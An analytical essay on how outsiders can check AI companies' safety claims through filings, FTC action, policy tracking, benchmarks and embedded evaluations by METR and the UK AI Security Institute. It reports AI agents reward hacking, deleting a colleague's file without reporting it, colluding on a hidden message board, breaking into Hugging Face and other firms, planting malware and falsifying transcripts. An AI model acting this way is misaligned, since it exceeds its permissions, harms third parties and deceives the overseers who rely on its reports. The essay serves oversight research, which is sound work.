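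The same statement may also have appealed to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first version, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. An investor could therefore read the statement as evidence that the plan was working. A company has little reason to exaggerate an ordinary risk factor, but this one could help sell shares, which makes an independent check more important.

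### Does the comparison with finance hold?

Investors and the public have different things to lose. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Someone with $10,000 in the company's shares has an expected loss of $1 a year, which no reasonable investor would care about. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, their loss stays the same however many more people die. The State of AI, an online publication, makes the general point that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial.

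Supporters of securities-style disclosure can reply that the interests of investors and the public still overlap a good deal. A developer that lost control of a model would face lawsuits and lose customers, so its investors want to know about weak controls. Anyone can read a public filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus, because Anthropic wrote so little about the risks to everyone else. This would solve the problem, provided that the second document had its own test of materiality, based on harm to the public, and that people other than shareholders could enforce it. Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh the interests of the people it affects, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

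A long disclosure isn't necessarily candid either. Anthropic's filing contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A company has reason to list every conceivable danger, because a buyer can't easily complain about a risk that was in the prospectus, but such a list doesn't help readers work out which dangers are likely. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate and complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. According to The State of AI, a company that describes the danger as bluntly as its staff do gives hostile lawyers a document to use against it, but if it plays the danger down, its staff may publicly contradict it.

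Even boilerplate becomes useful when it changes. Readers would have learned little from a single version of Anthropic's paragraph on acceleration, but by comparing three dated versions from a 15-day period they could see an admission and a decision. Voluntary policies can offer the same benefit if companies keep every version public, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, a company takes a smaller legal risk when it quietly weakens a blog post than when it misleads the buyers of its shares.

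The lack of agreed measures is a more serious problem. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss came from revaluing notes that became more valuable as the company did. An outsider can work out what each number means because everyone uses the same accounting rules. AI companies haven't even agreed on how to measure progress. The shared limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures. He welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at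 which models learn much of what makes them useful.

The lack of measures is less of a problem for counting how many training runs a company monitored than for deciding which gaps are serious enough to publish. Safety auditors could borrow SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but "a reasonable possibility" would be far too lenient a standard, since most people would want to hear about a gap that created even a 1% chance of mass deaths. Bad accounts tend to come to light eventually, when the cash runs out, but a control against a rare disaster might be useless for years without anyone noticing. An auditor would therefore have to test the control by attacking it, as well as check the records.

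Personal certification, tests of controls and the duty to publish serious weaknesses are therefore better candidates for AI than risk factors are. Companies could adopt them without revealing their control lists. But the SEC is unlikely to require any of this. In 2026 it proposed withdrawing its own rule on climate disclosures, which it now considers an overreach of its authority, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to be the "North Star" and disclosure rules to avoid "dictating corporate behavior", as quoted in Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). A rule designed to make developers improve their safety controls would, almost by definition, dictate corporate behavior.

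### Safety promises as consumer claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act for people who own no shares. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it normally presumes that an express claim matters to consumers.

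On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites Curi's source as saying that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With the marketing materials and internal records, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what it did. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its registration statement, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

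The FTC has turned voluntary promises into enforceable ones before. No general federal law requires American companies to publish a privacy policy, but for more than two decades the FTC has pursued companies that publish one and don't follow it. Its 2020 case against Zoom, the video-calling company, is closer to AI safety because customers could not have checked the company's claim themselves. The FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should have kept everyone but the participants out of a call, while holding keys that could have given it access. Similarly, if an AI company told customers that it monitored all its agents, but its logs showed that it had left some out, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

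A safety framework is a less obvious target than an advertisement. A company could argue that customers choose a chatbot for its price and abilities and have never read its policy on biological weapons. That argument would be weaker if the company marketed itself as the safe choice or sold to banks and hospitals that ask about security before buying. Vague promises would still be hard to enforce and, as with SB 53, companies might respond by promising less.

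The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can fine one that breaks a later order, as it did in 2019 when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over privacy violations. For verification, the orders may be more useful than the fines. Zoom's settlement required it to set up a security program and have an independent assessor examine the program every two years. A similar settlement with an AI developer would require regular outside assessments of its controls, which SB 53 does not require.

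## What can an outsider check without the company's permission?

Journalists, researchers and customers can't compel a company to hand over its records, as the FTC and California's Attorney General can. They have to rely on what the company publishes, how its released models behave, and what they learn from employees and accidents. With this evidence, they can check some safety claims well but can hardly check others at all.

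| A company's claim | How far public evidence can test it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "We published our framework on time" | Almost completely, from dated pages and archived copies | Whether staff follow the framework |
| "Our framework requires this safeguard" | Completely for the wording and any later change to it | What the writers meant by an ambiguous phrase |
| "Our released model rarely misbehaves" | Fairly well, since anyone with an account can test it | Rare behavior, and behavior in settings nobody tried |
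| "Our model weights are secure" | Hardly at all, unless a theft becomes public | Who has access, and whether the defenses would hold |
| "We monitor the models we use internally" | Hardly at all, unless an incident or an employee exposes a gap | Which models and training runs the monitoring covers |
| "This model has not crossed our risk threshold" | Partly for a public model, very little for an unreleased one | The full test results, and how the company weighed them |

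Public evidence can refute the last four claims more easily than it can confirm them. If thieves put a company's model weights online, the public would know that its security had failed. But years without a known theft could mean either that the security is good or that nobody noticed a theft.

Outsiders can sometimes also challenge a company's account of its thresholds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Within two weeks, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out for Astra. Calvin relied on OpenAI's published definition of the threshold, but he had behavior to compare with it only because of the break-in.

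### Tracking changes to documents

The easiest method is to save every version of a company's policy and look for changes. The Midas Project does this on a public dashboard called Watchtower and also compares the policies with what companies release.

Google's framework promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that uses more computation on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week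 after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

That inference is plausible but hard to check, since only Google knows which model was answering. Google's rule probably applied either way, because a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance on any model. Outsiders needed the further evaluations, but could rely only on what Google said about them.

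Outsiders who track a company's documents can see when the wording changes, but the company could switch off a control without changing its policy. Tracking also produces false alarms, because a company may drop a sentence that no longer fits its systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes with reasons.

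### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 signatories only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents were insufficient or the search found none.

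The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on who has access. Together, the 16 companies earned eight of 48 possible points, and eleven of them earned none.

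The eleven companies may still have protected their weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard. A company may also have good security reasons not to describe how it detects disloyal staff.

Suppose two companies each require three people to approve any copying of model weights. One mentions the rule on its website and the other keeps it on a private control list. An outsider scoring public commitments would give the first company a point and the second none, although their weights are equally safe. A third company could earn the point by publishing a rule that its staff ignore.

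Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may comply without publishing any evidence. They defend their method by arguing that the promises were public and that companies could probably reveal more without any downside. That is a good reason to grade companies on openness, but a reader who sees "17%" next to "model weight security" will take it as a grade for security. Scorers could prevent most of this confusion by reporting "no evidence" separately from "evidence of a breach".

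For the Seoul commitments, the simplest test is whether a company published a framework, though even this takes some judgment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the twenty signatories did not, including all three Chinese companies on its list. METR lists only six that published nothing, probably because it treats the partial documents from IBM and Samsung separately.

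Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal with existing practices.

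The criteria demand much more than the companies promised in the Seoul commitments, so these figures are not rates of compliance with those commitments. The figures also measure only the text of the companies' frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, for example, but some of them may use internal auditors to examine AI without mentioning it in their frameworks.

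The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. Its 37 indicators include test results for released models, safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

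Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The institute also sent each company a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record. Five companies answered. The four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) finished in the bottom four places. Not answering lowers a company's grade because it leaves the experts with less evidence in the company's favor, and because answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. These four companies may well have worse safety practices, but the grades can't establish that. xAI, which had answered the previous questionnaire, fell from fourth place to seventh, and its grade doesn't show how much of the fall was due to not answering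 this one.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that when it grades AI companies, it has difficulty separating poor transparency from poor practice and must assume that their official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough. A company could therefore earn the top grade even if its weights were easy to steal.

### Testing released models

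When outsiders test a released model, the company doesn't control the results. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats by taking a shortcut that passes a task's check but defeats the task's purpose. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and calculated how often each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

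OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

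Rare behavior is even harder to measure. A model that cheats once in 1,000 runs has about an 88% chance of not cheating in 125 runs. But a large customer might run the same model thousands of times a day.

How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With the strictest warning, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT‑6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. Hoang suggests that the model may have reasonably interpreted an unclear instruction. If so, its use of the program in the first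 20 games is weak evidence of dishonesty.

Testers also have to recognize cheating, which human reviewers and AI judges both sometimes miss. NIST warns that its counts reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute measure of how a model behaves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

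Different tests can therefore give very different results. The UK's AI Security Institute counts any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. In 475 runs of its hacking tests, GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models, tasks and rules all differ.

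Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it grades. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It publishes its data for each model, which helps readers look for bias. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

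The tracker tests one kind of control directly. Gray Swan attacks the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT‑6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and for Gemini 4 Neon it was 5.7% and 6.2%. Outsiders can measure these safeguards because they apply to every user of the model.

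Outsiders can't check most internal controls this way. A cheating rate of 0.8% doesn't show whether OpenAI monitors its own agents, how many employees can copy the weights, or whether the company would have delayed the release if its tests had gone badly. A rate of 62.8% doesn't show that Google's internal monitoring is poor either, because good monitors might catch a badly behaved model before it did any harm.

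A company may also run its models internally without the protections that customers get. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, says that companies' published evaluations may not represent where their models have actually been used (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI's public safeguards were off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic was also running Claude without the monitoring and classifiers of its public versions when its models hacked three companies during testing. Tests of either company's public products could not have revealed that these protections were missing internally.

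### Learning from incidents and whistleblowers

Incidents can reveal failures that no public test would reach, and a victim can be an independent source about them. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about that month's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, which isn't quite right about OpenAI.

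The argument fits Anthropic's incidents much better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another. If Anthropic had not searched, or had not disclosed what it found, the public would probably still not know about the break-ins.

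A count of incidents is a poor measure of safety because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more failures than one that doesn't. In a ranking by reported break-ins, Anthropic would have placed worse because it had searched. The count also omits how often a control had worked before it failed. Even the cause of an incident can be hard to establish from outside. METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days on OpenAI's premises to study how the agents had behaved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

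Employees can expose a gap before it causes an incident. But each employee sees only part of the company and may misunderstand the rest, and outsiders usually can't check an employee's account without the records behind it. Employees also take a risk by speaking, so the Future of Life Institute looks at how companies treat critics as well as at their written whistleblowing policies. It found that Meta's written policy was reasonable but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize the company. When no complaints emerge from a company, its employees may have nothing to report or may be afraid to speak.

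### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project built its case about GPT‑5.3‑Codex from public documents. In the system card for the February 2026 release, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but treated it as High as a precaution.

For models at this level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. At launch, OpenAI announced safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). These measures mainly guard against people misusing the model, though training and monitoring may also restrain the model itself. The Midas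 Project saw no sign of the specific safeguards against misbehavior by the model. Gallagher notes that OpenAI had acknowledged, deep in the system card, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project therefore alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the system card had clarified wording that the company called ambiguous. In OpenAI's view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT‑5.3‑Codex and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

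The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. Outsiders can read the framework as well as OpenAI can, and several who did, including Calvin, found no ambiguity. OpenAI also gave its clarification in the same document as the release it excused. A rule does little to restrain a company that can clarify its meaning just when it would otherwise apply. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework first, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

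It is harder to say whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests of related abilities. It concluded that the model lacked this autonomy even though it couldn't be sure, whereas in cybersecurity it assumed that the model had reached High because it couldn't rule that out. The proxy results may have been clear enough to justify the conclusion about autonomy, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's interpretation of them.

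Outsiders couldn't check several facts that would have helped settle the dispute. They couldn't find out when OpenAI had adopted the narrower reading of its rule, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group had objected. OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if the group had recorded that reading months before the release rather than the week before. Outsiders also couldn't tell which safeguards against misbehavior, if any, OpenAI was running on its internal copies of the model. The Attorney General could have demanded the records, but a representative told Nolan that the office could not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

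## What have evaluators learned inside the companies, and what reached the public?

The facts that might have settled the dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex were in OpenAI's records. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators see some records of this kind. Anthropic has also begun embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The main cases differ in what the evaluators could examine and how much evidence they could publish.

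| Case | Access and time | Question | Finding | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | How much faster are the models improving, and how much of that is due to AI? | About twice as fast, mostly because of AI | The conclusions, but less than half of the most informative evidence |
| METR on Anthropic's August risk report | The private version of the report, during the same 11 weeks | Was Anthropic right about the risk from automated research? | The risk was low, but the report understated the acceleration | The main differences between the public and private wording |
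| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | About 1,300 full transcripts and 70,000 messages; six days on site | How did the agents that attacked Hugging Face behave? | About 700 agents took part | A long, detailed account with some quotations paraphrased |
| UK AI Security Institute on Astra | Models with their cyber safeguards switched off | Can the models break into a well-designed network alone? | Yes | A paper on the tests |

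The longest of these investigations, at Anthropic, left readers with the least to check.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's team began its investigation at Anthropic on August 12 and finished on October 29, with a workload equal to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, as well as forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

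METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them. For an earlier project, described in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models and read their reasoning.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

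Inside access made a real difference to what evaluators could conclude. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise steady progress. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. METR put all the models on one timeline by the date each became available to most Anthropic employees. Anthropic had already disclosed part of the trend in a recent system card, which gave an estimate of about 1.7.

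The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would gain only about five extra weeks of progress a year. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. The benchmarks therefore make some acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling.

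METR then tried to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure subjective and very uncertain.

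In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster work on each experiment doesn't speed up the training run that follows, and many experiments lead nowhere, so a company could sincerely report the 12-fold figure and still give outsiders a badly exaggerated idea of its progress.

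Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result, so it may not hold for open-ended research. AP (2026) left out these qualifications in its one-sentence summary, which said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

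### What Anthropic redacted

METR based its judgment on more than benchmarks, and the published report omits most of the other evidence. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed them, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

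The redactions make METR's conclusion about the future the hardest to check. METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. If that is right, it is more worrying than the doubling, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can at least dispute the 1.9 figure, because they know which assumptions change it.

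METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another group of experts might have reached a different number from the same data. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

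METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed. This gives readers a modest reason to trust the conclusion, though it doesn't show that the team weighed the evidence correctly.

Three weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wanted evaluators to "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of its models. The public mostly got the conclusions, rather than the evidence, about the speed of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full report.

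Redactions don't always weaken a report this much. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT‑5 in 2025, it left out some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato listed these omissions when a reader asked, and said none of them had affected the conclusions. How much is redacted therefore matters less than whether the conclusions depend on the missing material, and usually only the evaluator and the company can tell readers whether they do.

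### The correction to the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

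The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, since 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic's policy makes a doubling one of the conditions for its threshold on AI that speeds up AI research. A reader who saw "not yet" would have concluded that the company was short of the threshold, when the company wasn't sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

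An outsider with only the public report could not have found this problem, because nothing in the public sentence was false. METR needed to see the private text and be able to report the difference. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, so it deserves some credit for letting an embarrassing comparison through. But the correction appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models it concerned. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its old pace, it had by then made progress that would once have taken more than seven months. Five days after the correction, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

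METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR saw the unredacted text both times.

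The company's February 2026 report received a worse review. That May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research, which is what METR's own investigation found six months later.

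An outside review can be narrower than readers assume. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In an updated review, METR noted that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence. Readers who knew only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have thought that it also approved of withholding the evidence.

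### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR's August 2026 report on the OpenAI incident gave the public much more information. OpenAI shared more than 70,000 messages and files its agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says people had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible.

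The transcripts also contained evidence of the agents' motive. Many of the agents had received hacking tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could have seen the intrusion but not the agents' reasoning.

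The investigators were supposed to visit OpenAI only once, for two days. Their report on that visit raised questions about how the company had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back to clear these up and run more experiments. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. If they had been held to two days, they would have published a worse account and might not have known what was wrong with it.

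Like Anthropic, OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but it redacted less. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR included marked paraphrases of others. OpenAI also removed some figures. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra, one of the three investigators, told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine", which nobody could say about the Anthropic assessment.

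The subject matter helps explain the contrast, because a competitor learns little of commercial value from a transcript of agents cheating on a test but might learn a lot from a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research.

The investigation had important limits. There was far too much text for three people to read, so AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable" did much of the analysis. The data left out a small part of the OpenAI agents' activity, and those agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though every case it found was small. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

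OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR therefore established a good deal about what the agents did but almost nothing about whether OpenAI responded adequately. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring in a separate project, listed on its website as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

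OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day as METR. OpenAI says that METR's assessment informed its analysis and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. Agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and had METR's findings when it wrote its own report.

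### Outside support for a "Critical" rating

Outsiders can also sometimes test a company's decision that a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI concluded in September that GPT‑6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, reported that its own tests supported this rating for both GPT‑6 Astra and the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra.

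For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated company network, reviewed its design for security and did not plant any way to break in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT‑5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the test at least separated a weaker model from a stronger one.

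AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. This was the right way to check the rating, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model is able to do. But with the safeguards off, the results don't measure how well they protect the public. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, because nobody was actively defending it and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. OpenAI's definition refers to hardened targets and well-defended real systems, so results from this network support the rating but don't prove it.

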